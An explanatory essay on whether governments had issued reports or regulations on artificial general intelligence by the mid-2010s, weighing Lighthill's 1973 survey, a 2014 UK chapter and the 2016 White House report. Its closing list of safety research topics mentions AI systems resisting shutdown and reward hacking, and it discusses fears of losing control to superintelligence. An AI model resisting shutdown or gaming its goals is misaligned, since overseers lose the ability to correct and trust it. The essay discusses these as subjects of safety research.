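# Did any government report or regulation specifically address artificial general intelligence by the mid-2010s?

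## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Nobody had built one by the mid-2010s. Companies and armed forces were using narrow AI, which is built for a specific task or field such as translation, driving or image recognition. But some researchers expected AGI within decades, thought it might be dangerous, and wanted governments to prepare for it. The claim at issue is that by about 2015 or 2016 no government report or regulation dealt specifically with AGI.

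The most useful contemporary source is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that cites more than 300 works and covers the proposals being discussed at the time, from laws and treaties to designs for safe machines. Kaj Sotala was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Roman Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville. The article went online on 19 December 2014.

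### AGI, narrow AI and superintelligence

Sotala and Yampolskiy separated narrow AI from AGI by breadth. A chess program may play better than any person but be useless for everything else, and adapting a narrow system to a new task often takes major changes or a complete redesign. An AGI would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. They said in a note that they drew a sharp line only for simplicity. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whose work they reviewed, went further, holding that no clear division exists and that attempts to set criteria for one had failed. Published definitions also differ in how much breadth they require. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, requires human-level performance only on "a wide range of tasks", not the full range.

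In a blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) writes that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title for a book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel was not especially fond of the term but preferred it to alternatives such as "strong AI". He writes that the book came out in 2005, and that only some years later did he learn that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the same words in 1997. Gubrud's paper, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites in a note on definitions of AGI, was about nanotechnology and international security. It described systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase therefore began in a discussion of security policy, but it was little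 used before the middle of the 2000s, and an official writing in 1990 or 2000 would have used other words for the same idea.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. A machine that matched people in every field but did not exceed them would be an AGI without being superintelligent.

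Many writers connect the two through the intelligence explosion, a hypothesis that the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than people can design a still better designer, and after enough rounds human intelligence is far behind. The argument also requires that some available improvements considerably raise the rate of further improvement, a premise that Sotala and Yampolskiy stated when reporting Eliezer Yudkowsky's version. Drew McDermott doubted this premise because nobody could point to a good example of an algorithm that can be improved indefinitely. J. Storrs Hall objected that a lone AGI would do better economically by trading with others than by spending its resources on improving itself, though he allowed that a community of AGIs trading among themselves might still leave people behind.

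The intelligence explosion is popularly called "the singularity", which makes old documents harder to search because the word has also been used for change that doesn't necessarily involve thinking machines. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam used it for a point at which ever faster technological change makes human affairs unrecognisable.

### How the subject reached the public in 2014 and 2015

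Until 2014, the discussion was largely among specialists. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that year from Oxford University Press, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to consider it fully. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In October, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level" (quoted in Scherer 2016, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Bill Gates voiced concern in January 2015, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak did so in March.

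The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce risks to humanity's survival, also published an open letter on AI in January 2015. The *Washington Post* reported on 12 January that Musk, Hawking and researchers at Google had joined forces to avoid the "pitfalls" of the technology. Three days later the institute announced a $10 million gift from Musk.

The date attached to the claim matters because government work prompted by the debate was more likely to appear in 2016 than in 2015. Before the second half of 2014, a civil servant could easily have missed the subject. That was much harder after January 2015, but an office that took up AGI in response to that month's letter would have had to commission, write and clear a report within eleven months to publish it that year.

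### Who said that governments had done nothing

The plainest statement from the period comes from a student paper, *AGI Risk and Friendly AI Policy Solutions* (Nota, 1 May 2015). Nota cited Sotala and Yampolskiy for the claim that there had been "no regulatory legislative action to protect against AGI risks". Nota also wrote that the subject had aroused little or no political interest, relying on a February 2015 *Washington Monthly* article in which David Atkins argued that worrying about AI was inconvenient for both American parties.

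Nota inferred that "no such law exists" from the fact that Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned no existing statute on AGI. In their section on regulation, they predicted that "AGI regulation seems unlikely in the near future" because mainstream academic opinion did not regard AGI as a serious threat. The rest of the section lists proposals, none of which they described as enacted. Bill Hibbard wanted international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value human well-being. James Hughes wanted state agencies like those that oversee earlier technologies. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a law under which a federal board would review dangerous research and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson made the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another technology.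 If there was, states would have to regulate or suspend the research. John McGinnis opposed regulation and asked governments to fund research on safe AGI instead.

The dates weaken the inference a little further. The first version of the survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, came out as a technical report in July 2013, and the journal accepted the survey on 13 November 2014. Most of the survey's information on governments therefore concerns the years before the public debate, but Nota was using it to describe May 2015.

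Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, reached a similar view while studying who should pay when an AI system causes harm. In his draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, dated 30 May 2015, he wrote that AI had so far arisen in a "regulatory vacuum". Apart from a few American states' legislation on autonomous vehicles and drones, he found "very few laws or regulations" on the particular problems of AI, and almost no court decisions. Since he was writing about AI of every kind, and the exceptions he named concerned vehicles and drones, his finding leaves little room for a law on general intelligence. It does not rule one out, however, because "very few" allows for some and the exceptions he named were all American.

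Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies*, found that technologies such as AI did not fit neatly within existing international legal regimes, leaving any country more or less free to develop them. *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies commentary on Scherer's article, added that even debate about the government's role had generally been lacking.

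All of these writers discussed rules, or politics in general. None of them stated that no government had issued a *report* on AGI, so that half of the claim has less support from contemporary testimony and depends much more on reading the documents themselves.

### The five parts of the claim

The claim "No official report or regulation specifically on AGI by the mid-2010s" has five parts, each of which can be read strictly or loosely. Strict readings make the claim easier to defend because fewer documents count as counterexamples.

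| Part | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A government, parliament or organisation of states issued the text in its own name | A public body commissioned, funded or hosted it |
| Report or regulation | A finished, published report, or a binding rule | Also drafts, evidence to inquiries, guidance, strategies and advice |
| Specifically | AGI is the main subject | Part of a broader text discusses AGI |
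| AGI | The text uses the term, or another term with the same meaning | It uses any neighbouring idea, such as superintelligence or the singularity |
| By the mid-2010s | By the end of 2015 | By the end of January 2017 |

The term "official" can be misapplied. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, held a meeting on long-term AI futures. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the conclusions of its "presidential panel", which was sceptical of AGI risk but thought more research worthwhile. "Presidential" refers to the association's president, so the panel isn't official even on the loose reading unless a public body backed it. The same applies to the organisations that Nota listed as most heavily involved in AGI risk, which were MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and two university centres, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge. None of them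 is a government agency.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or directive that those it addresses must obey. A strategy or set of recommendations may influence a ministry for years without binding anyone. The claim covers both reports and regulations, and it may be true of one but not the other, since a government can publish a study of AGI without changing the law.

Documents vary in how specifically they deal with AGI. The least specific treatment is a passing mention, a sentence about human-level machines that could be cut from a speech or report without affecting its argument. An AGI passage is a part of a broader document that defines AGI, judges how likely it is, or recommends something about it. The most specific is a dedicated document, which has AGI as its main subject. Among unofficial texts, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is a dedicated document, while Wilson's paper contains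 at most an AGI passage because it covers bioengineering and nanotechnology as well as AI. An AGI passage satisfies the loose reading of "specifically", but a passing mention satisfies neither reading.

A government document can address AGI without using that term. The White House report of October 2016 used "General AI", which means the same thing, so it meets the strict reading. A text about autonomous weapons or unmanned aircraft meets neither reading, however advanced the machines, because autonomy is the ability to act without human direction, and a very narrow system can have it.

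The strict cut-off date is the end of 2015, and the wide one is the end of January 2017. A good deal happened in the thirteen months between them. According to PBS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, the Obama administration announced a working group on AI across its agencies in May 2016, and the group had produced several reports and 23 recommendations by the end of the year. The wide cut-off includes January 2017 to cover work that officials and their advisers did in 2016 and released shortly afterwards.

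Each of the claim's five parts can be read strictly or loosely, independently of the others. If every part is read strictly, only a government publication devoted to AGI and issued by December 2015 would disprove the claim. If every part is read loosely, a few paragraphs on superintelligence in a study that a ministry paid for in 2016 would be enough. A verdict of "true" or "false" therefore means little without a statement of which readings it assumes.

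### What can support a negative claim

One qualifying document would refute the claim, but support for it has to be indirect. A writer's failure to mention such documents is evidence that none existed if the writer was looking for them, could have found them, and had a reason to mention them. Sotala and Yampolskiy come fairly close to meeting these conditions. They set out to map the field and supported regulation in general terms, and an existing law would have been the natural opening for their section on regulation. They also cited official texts that helped their argument. To show the pressure to automate, they used a report on autonomous systems by the chief scientist of the US Air Force and a 2000 instruction from Congress that a third of the forces' deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010. A government report on AGI would have served them better than either. However, they warned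 that their review was not exhaustive, and they were collecting proposals, most of them from academics, rather than searching government archives.

The official documents that come closest to addressing AGI also provide evidence. If they give it only a paragraph, or concern something else, it is less likely that a dedicated document exists and everyone overlooked it. Other sources strengthen the survey's claim only if they are independent of it. Nota adds no weight because it takes its statement about legislation from the survey, but Scherer does add some.

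Classified papers are the most obvious gap. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that AGI could give an immense military advantage to the first country to build it, and that intelligence agencies were already investing heavily in AI to analyse surveillance data. A secret assessment of AGI from before 2016 is quite possible, and no search of public sources could exclude it. A secret regulation is less likely, because a rule that binds companies and universities has to reach them and would normally leave a public trace.

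Language also limits this evidence. The witnesses quoted above all wrote in English, mostly about the United States, and could all have missed a study published by a Japanese, Korean, Chinese or Russian ministry. Again, they are less likely to have missed a law than a report, because lawyers in other countries tend to write about new laws.

Of the limits on a search, older vocabulary is the one that careful searching can reduce most. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave "strong AI" and "human-level AI" as terms closely related to AGI. A search for "AGI" alone would miss any official text that used those terms, or that wrote of "the singularity" or of machines as intelligent as people. A wider search also brings false hits. Philosophers use "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, regardless of how many tasks it can do. Each hit therefore has to be read in context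 before it counts as a document about AGI.

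## What counts as a government report: official writing on human-level machines up to 2015

Before 2016, public bodies in Britain and the United States published at least four texts that deal with machines at least as intelligent as people. The earliest came out in 1973 and the latest in November 2014. Outside authors wrote three, and an economist working for a committee of Congress wrote the fourth. None states government policy, so whether any counts as a government report depends on how much official backing such a report needs.

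### Degrees of official standing

A government commits itself most when it adopts a position, for example by publishing a policy paper that ministers have approved or by formally accepting a recommendation. A department's own study commits it less, because ministers can ignore the findings even though officials wrote the study and the department published it under its own name. A legislative committee's staff paper comes from people who work for elected members, who may never have voted on it. When a public body commissions a study, it chooses the question, and outside authors are responsible for the content. A chapter by outside authors in a government volume commits the government least, because the public body publishes the chapter but usually disclaims its views.

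In the strict sense, a text is official only if a government or parliament issues it in its own name. Adopted positions and a department's own studies meet this standard. Commissioned studies and chapters by outside contributors are official only in a looser sense. Staff papers are a borderline case because the committee's name is on the cover, but a single member may be responsible for the text.

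These differences can be hard to see from a report's title. The UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's first annual report, on innovation and risk, came out in 2014 in two volumes. Walport and Craig (2014) wrote the main volume, *Innovation*. Mark Walport was the adviser and Claire Craig directed the Government Office for Science, so it is a department's own study. The chapter that discusses general AI is in the companion volume, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), subtitled "Evidence and Case Studies", which was written by contributors from academia, industry and elsewhere outside government. Its editors asked readers to cite it, like the main volume, as the "Annual Report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser 2014", so a reference to "the Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report" could mean either one.

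### Commissioned studies

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council was receiving more and more funding applications for AI research. According to the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council was the main funder of British university science. Its head, Brian Flowers, wanted an assessment by someone outside the field and chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. For his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and talking or writing to researchers. He called the report a "highly personal view" and took sole responsibility for its opinions. The council published it early in 1973 with comments by four scientists.

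Lighthill divided AI research by purpose into automating particular industrial, military or scientific jobs, using computers to model the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" activity between them, building robots. He used "robot" to mean any automatic device that mimics a range of human functions without replacing people in useful work, so a chess program was a robot. Most of his discussion of general intelligence comes under robot-building.

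Lighthill had encountered the idea of AGI, although the term did not yet exist. Scientists he described as able and respected had written to him that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base". He also received predictions that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2000.

Lighthill thought these predictions were unrealistic, mainly because of what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that works from general logical principles has to search through possible combinations of the facts it holds, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Twenty items have about a million subsets and forty have about a trillion, so faster computers help little. The methods that did work were heuristic, which for him meant that the programmers had stored a large amount of human experience with that type of problem.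 Such a program could succeed in its own field, but the stored experience was of little use in any other. His best example was a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their mass spectra, and he credited its results to very detailed chemical knowledge.

Lighthill used chess as a test case. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like strong amateurs at an English county club. They chose moves by maximising a score for each position, using a formula that people had built from their own knowledge of the game. The computer contributed speed and reliability. Lighthill also highly praised a recent and much admired program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a table. But he noted that even a large computer could barely manage slow conversation about that tiny world, and he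 expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider one.

Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program, which he called the coveted long-term goal of AI, "seems as remote as ever". He reported that those who had studied the work generally believed that highly general learning systems with a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate further ahead. The passage on general-purpose machines takes up about two of the survey's roughly twenty pages.

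Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version omits his specific comments on British research. But he predicted that robot-building would lose prestige and then funding, and that AI would split up as its parts joined the fields that used them. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, read this as a condemnation of basic research. In a reply reproduced with the survey in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, he objected that the middle category had its own clear aim, to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour and describe them formally. He argued that the applied work and the brain research would hardly flourish without it.

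The survey had large consequences for a text with so little formal authority. According to Chilton Computing, a historical archive, it set off a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and the funding council that lasted almost a decade. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, also writes in *Brain boxes* (2025) that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. He questions Lighthill's independence too. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost. Bushell cites the historian Jon Agar's finding that Lighthill received a fairly strong steer about what the council expected. If so, the survey was closer to the council's opinion than its "personal view" label suggests, though the council did not issue it as its own.

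The AI programmes that British public bodies and foreign governments adopted in these years, at least those on record in this debate, were narrower. Lighthill approved of a £40 million Japanese government programme to automate factory assembly. In Britain, the next large effort began with a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" in September 1982. The council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, accepted the meeting's findings, and they became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing research programme. The council had therefore adopted a position, but on software that applies stored expertise, the approach Lighthill had thought promising.

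More than thirty years after Lighthill, the Horizon Scanning Centre of Britain's Office of Science and Innovation paid for 246 summary papers on developments that might matter over the next fifty years. The consultancy Outsights and the polling firm Ipsos MORI produced some of them, and the American Institute for the Future produced others. "Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?", one of the Outsights–Ipsos MORI papers, came out in December 2006. The roboticist Alan Winfield read it after newspapers had reported that robots would get rights. According to Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, the paper was a little over 700 words long, and its message was that if robots gain artificial intelligence, people may call for them to have human rights.

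*UK research calls for robot rights*, a summary by techpartner.news, describes the paper's scenario, in which machines with "true artificial intelligence" would vote, pay tax and perform military service. States would owe them income support, housing and perhaps repairs as a form of healthcare. According to *Robots & Rights*, the programme of a later public event, the paper also predicted a "monumental shift" if robots became able to reproduce, improve themselves or develop artificial intelligence. Self-improvement is also the central premise of the intelligence explosion, but the surviving summaries contain no argument about how far it might go.

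The paper gave no estimate of how likely such robots were, as a *USA Today* report reproduced by Slice of SciFi (2006) noted. The report added that the authors did not expect the issue to arise for at least another twenty years. According to The Register (2006), an author from Outsights explained that they had started from leading sources on existing trends and then used "alternative material", including interviews and blogs. Sir David King, then Chief Scientific Adviser, presented the whole set as a way to stimulate debate. "We're not in the business of predicting the future", he said, in a statement that Azara Blog's *More pointless "research" looking into the future* (2006) copied from the press. In April 2007 a publicly funded network of robotics researchers used the paper as the starting point for a public discussion in London.

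The robot-rights paper was mainly about the legal and social treatment of sufficiently intelligent robots. On a generous reading, it is the only one of the four texts devoted to human-level machines, since a robot that could vote, hold property and serve in an army would need broad abilities. But whether a machine should have rights is a different question from whether it can do the full range of cognitive tasks. Many people would base rights on the capacity to feel, which an AGI might lack and a much less capable machine might have.

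### A congressional committee's staff paper

In March 2007 the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both houses of the US Congress, released a 20-page study titled *Nanotechnology*. The cover lists Jim Saxton, a Republican from New Jersey, as ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party. Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist on the staff, signed the text.

The study is about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kennedy adopted four generations of products from Mihail Roco, who had coordinated American policy on nanotechnology, and added a possible fifth, which he called "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". Drawing on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he assumed that competition and demand for material goods would keep technology advancing. At some point AI would speed up discovery, and intelligent machines would produce findings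 too complex for people to understand. Technology would then solve most present problems, if necessary through the computers that people eventually built.

Kennedy introduced this with the mistaken claim that the growth rate of every exponential curve eventually becomes almost infinite. If a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = kx, then x = x₀eᵏᵗ, which gets very large but has a finite value and a finite rate of growth at every date. To become infinite at a definite date T, a quantity has to grow faster than exponentially, as when dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(k(T − t)). A singularity in this sense therefore needs an argument that progress feeds back on itself more strongly than in exponential growth, and Kennedy did not give one. He also did not commit himself to the forecast, moving on with the words "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity".

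Kennedy came back to the subject in a section on dangers. Bill Joy, former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, had warned in 2000 that advances in computing would create an intelligence superior to ours that might not act solely in our interest. Kennedy found Joy's forecast of where technology was heading much more believable than his fears about the harm it would do. He argued that the benefits of technology had far outweighed the dangers in the past, and that society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them. He saw no way to avoid this danger without giving up the benefits of greater automation.

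Elsewhere Kennedy predicted software that would duplicate and even improve on many aspects of human intelligence, while admitting that AI had lagged behind its supporters' hopes. These passages total less than two pages. They are more than a passing mention, since Kennedy explained the idea and judged the risk. But he recommended nothing about AI. His policy advice was to put clear labels on products that use nanotechnology, require disclosure of safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration, and give an independent budget to the body that coordinates federal research. He generally wanted regulation to address specific, identified risks and rest on scientific evidence, so there was little basis for regulating a machine that did not exist.

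Later descriptions have given the singularity more prominence than Kennedy did. C-SPAN's *Joint Economic Committee*, using text from Wikipedia, describes the study as addressing "issues such as Nanotechnology and the Technological singularity". When Saxton presented the study, he instead emphasized advances in many fields and gave smaller circuits and memory components as his example, as quoted in Nanowerk's *U.S. Congress sees bright future for nanotechnology* (2007).

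Kennedy, writing from inside Congress in a paper that surveyed federal policy on emerging technologies, also observed "relatively little serious debate among policymakers over possible long-term existential threats to mankind". He had just discussed Joy's three fears, so the remark covers superior machine intelligence as well as runaway nanodevices and engineered diseases. It supports the view that no American government report on AGI existed by 2007, although he was describing debate in general and had mainly nanotechnology in mind.

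### An outside chapter in a government volume

The fullest discussion of AGI in the four texts appeared in the evidence volume of the 2014 annual report. Walport (2014) presented the report in a speech, *Launch of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report 2014*, published on 19 November that year. In Chapter 10 of the evidence volume, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord (2014) of the University of Oxford defined an existential risk as one that could end humanity early or permanently wreck its prospects of a good future. They discussed engineered diseases and AI at length, and the chapter included a separate case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge on deliberate changes to the climate.

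Beckstead and Ord's section on AI runs to about two pages. They first distinguished narrow systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's Watson, from the general AI that some researchers were trying to build, which would "think and plan across all the domains that humans can". They added that such general AI existed only in very primitive forms.

For evidence about timing, they used a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had written to the 100 most-cited AI researchers in 2012 and received 29 replies. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is slightly less than the full range of tasks. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. For the overall effect on humanity, the corresponding figures were 20% for extremely good, 40% for on balance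 good, 19% for more or less neutral, 13% for on balance bad and 8% for extremely bad, which Müller and Bostrom equated with existential catastrophe.

Beckstead and Ord warned against accepting these figures uncritically. Expertise in building AI systems does not make researchers good at forecasting social effects, and past predictions about AI had a mixed record. The percentages expressed personal confidence, and the 29 who replied might not have been typical. Beckstead and Ord also compared the survey with the more sceptical conclusions of the 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but objected that the panel had not explained its scepticism and had included none of the worried researchers and no members of the public.

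Beckstead and Ord concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, since some researchers saw a real chance of disaster and others dismissed it. They called for deeper investigation of the problem and possible responses, and wanted governments to include long-term risks from AI in their horizon scanning. Their argument needs only a small probability of disaster because the potential loss is so large. By itself, that reasoning would justify attention to almost any imagined catastrophe, but they limited it to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". A sceptic can accept the argument and still deny that 29 questionnaire replies provide that baseline.

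They took nearly the opposite view from Kennedy on managing such risks. He trusted society to deal with dangers as they became apparent. They agreed that technology had so far done much more good than harm, but argued that governments have to prepare while the threat is still speculative, because trial and error is useless where the first error may be final. They also explained that governments might fail to prepare because the costs of regulation would fall on regulators and particular industries, while the benefits would be widely spread, largely invisible and often enjoyed by people not yet born.

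The British government had already done a little of what Beckstead and Ord asked. Its horizon scanners had published the robot-rights paper eight years earlier, but that paper gave no estimate of likelihood and focused on what people might owe to machines. Beckstead and Ord wanted an assessment of whether machines might destroy or disempower people. The 2014 volume did not commit the government to making one, since according to a notice at the front, its views "do not represent policy of any government or organisation".

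### The closest counterexample

All four texts are finished, published reports or parts of them, and all came out before the end of 2015. On the strict reading, they therefore pass two of the test's five parts, but they differ on the other three.

| Text | Official | Specifically | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, published 1973 | Loose: a public funder commissioned and published it | Loose: about two pages | Strict in the predictions he discusses, looser in his own conclusion |
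| Robot-rights paper, 2006 | Loose: a government office commissioned it | Arguable: the whole paper, but its main subject is rights | Loose: "artificial intelligence" of a human-like kind |
| Joint Economic Committee, 2007 | Borderline: a committee study under one member's name | Loose: less than two pages | Loose: the singularity and superior intelligence |
| Beckstead and Ord, 2014 | Loose: a government office published it and disclaimed the views | Loose: about two pages | Strict: AI with general capabilities |

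The chapter by Beckstead and Ord comes closest to a government report on AGI. It explicitly describes AGI, gives evidence on when it might arrive, and makes a recommendation to governments. Lighthill had a greater effect on policy, but he was advising a funding council on the state of a research field and treated general intelligence as one of that field's unfulfilled hopes. The robot-rights paper could be considered more specifically about human-level machines, but only if discussing their rights counts as discussing AGI.

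The chapter still fails the strict readings of "official" and "specifically". The government published it without adopting its views, and the section on AI takes up about a third of a six-page chapter in a twelve-chapter volume. If both words are read loosely, the chapter is a counterexample from November 2014, more than a year before the strict cut-off. None of these British and American texts refutes the claim on the strict reading, but we can't tell from them what governments elsewhere had published by then.

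## What counts as addressing AGI: the White House report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines AGI, forecasts how far off it is and draws a conclusion about policy. The council coordinates science policy across the American executive branch, and government staff wrote the text, so the report has the official standing that Beckstead and Ord's chapter lacked. It came out more than nine months after the strict cut-off but within the wide one. Because most of it is about narrow AI, it is a good test of how much a broad report must say about AGI to count as addressing it specifically.

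### How officials prepared it

On 3 May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced several new actions on AI. That month the council set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from seven offices of the president's staff and twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. One of its standing tasks was to watch for milestones in AI development.

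Between 24 May and 7 July the White House held five public workshops with universities and other partners, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop, on safety and control, was the one most closely related to worries about AGI. Dario Amodei spoke there about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he had written with five colleagues on how learning systems go wrong.

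The office also asked for written comments of up to 2,000 words, and had received 161 when the request closed on 22 July. The White House (2016), which released them on 6 September, said they came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. The collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2016), opens with several very short replies from members of the public. One mentioned *The Terminator* and predicted that self-aware robots would work only for their own survival. Another said they welcomed the new overlords. A third warned that the law gave no protection against superintelligence in the hands of a few people, and wanted legislation to put AI technology in the public domain. Specialists also replied, including staff of MIRI, OpenAI, Google and Boeing, and several discussed AGI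 by name, so the officials had plenty of material on the subject when they decided how much space to give it.

The council's Committee on Technology reviewed the finished report and concurred with it. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, signed the covering letter. The report is therefore at least a government study. On AGI it is slightly more than that, because it presents the policy conclusion as the committee's own assessment.

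### General AI and the "broad chasm"

The National Science and Technology Council defined General AI, its name for AGI, as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". By calling the system "notional", the Council conceded that none existed. The definition refers to apparently intelligent behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the machine has a mind, the issue that makes "strong AI" ambiguous.

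The council saw "a broad chasm" between General AI and the narrow AI of its day. Researchers had tried for decades to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems, but had made little progress. The council explained in a footnote that each narrow problem had needed its own combination of common tools and specially written algorithms, so nobody could generalise any one solution. Lighthill had made a similar point in 1973 about programs that relied on stored human experience.

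The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. In their letter, Holdren and Smith judged it "very unlikely" that machines would have broadly applicable intelligence at the human level within 20 years.

The council then described the intelligence explosion and the fear that people might at best lose control of their destiny and at worst become extinct. It added in a footnote that such growth was far from certain and perhaps impossible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after passing the human level. It contrasted this fear with a more positive view in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates. The council treated the two views unequally, attributing the hopeful one to "many researchers" but linking the fearful one to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders".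 Researchers at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford had sent in comments on the risks of advanced AI a few months earlier, so the fear had academic support that the passage does not mention.

### The argument for "little impact"

The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its reasoning, scattered over two pages, has three premises:

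1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, almost exactly the same policies are right whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to build the capacity to handle long-term risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The claim that the policies are the same is the most interesting of these, because if it is true, officials don't have to decide who is right about superintelligence. If one set of policies gives the best result whether or not the fears are justified, it is the best choice whatever the probability that they are. An official who thinks that probability is one in a thousand can then support the same policies as an official who thinks it is one in three.

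The weak point is the word "almost". Suppose a policy outside the shared set brings a net benefit *B* if the fears are justified and a net harm *C* if they aren't. On average it is worth adopting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the fears are justified. If *p* is 1%, *B* has to be more than 99 times *C*, which would rule out most policies in most fields. But Beckstead and Ord had argued that the potential loss here was humanity's whole future, and on that assumption *B* could easily be large enough. A few exceptions could therefore matter more than all the policies the two sides agree on. The council named no exceptions and gave no reason to think them minor.

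### How safe was the assumption of distance?

The council's claim that General AI was far off supports its claim about policy. It said the right policies would be the same whether or not fears about General AI were justified, but only for the near to medium term. If General AI were ten years away, preparing for it would be a near-term task.

*The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, a HuffPost commentary published that October, did not dispute the argument's logic, only its assumption that "the long-term concerns of AI really are long-term". It offered thin evidence, mainly Elon Musk's warnings and his remark that AI was advancing exponentially.

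The council's own footnotes give better grounds for doubt. It reported that expert estimates of the arrival date ran from 2030, only fourteen years away, to centuries ahead. In a survey it cited, half of respondents thought General AI at least 50% likely by 2040. It also cited a large retrospective review of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. The council used this record to discourage optimism, citing Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would outplay people at chess within a decade, which took forty years to come true. But a forecast that General AI will not arrive for decades also looks more than ten years ahead, so the review should lower confidence in it too.

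The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy agreed with the council in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017). He wrote that progress towards AGI had been disappointing and showed no sign of improving in the foreseeable future. He called the celebrated narrow systems "idiot savants" and thought the public needed to see them that way, since people who see a machine excel at Go naturally expect it to cope with driving a car. He complained that the report did not address this misunderstanding, but the council did warn in a footnote against inferring broad ability from success at one task. It made no recommendation about informing the public.

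"At least decades" was a defensible summary of what most specialists believed in 2016. But the estimate was too uncertain to justify the policy conclusion alone, so that conclusion depends mostly on the claim about sameness.

### Would the same policies be right either way?

The written comments provide surprisingly good evidence that they would. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, posted on 20 October 2016, quotes passages from more than a dozen of them. MIRI chose the passages, so they show the range of expert opinion but not how common each view was.

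Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Yet he called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and for money to support it. Bostrom, at the other end of the debate, listed four research topics that were ready for funding:

- scalable oversight, or keeping a learning system on course when people can rarely check its work
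- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist being switched off
- reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a destructive way
- value learning, or inferring what people want without asking them directly.

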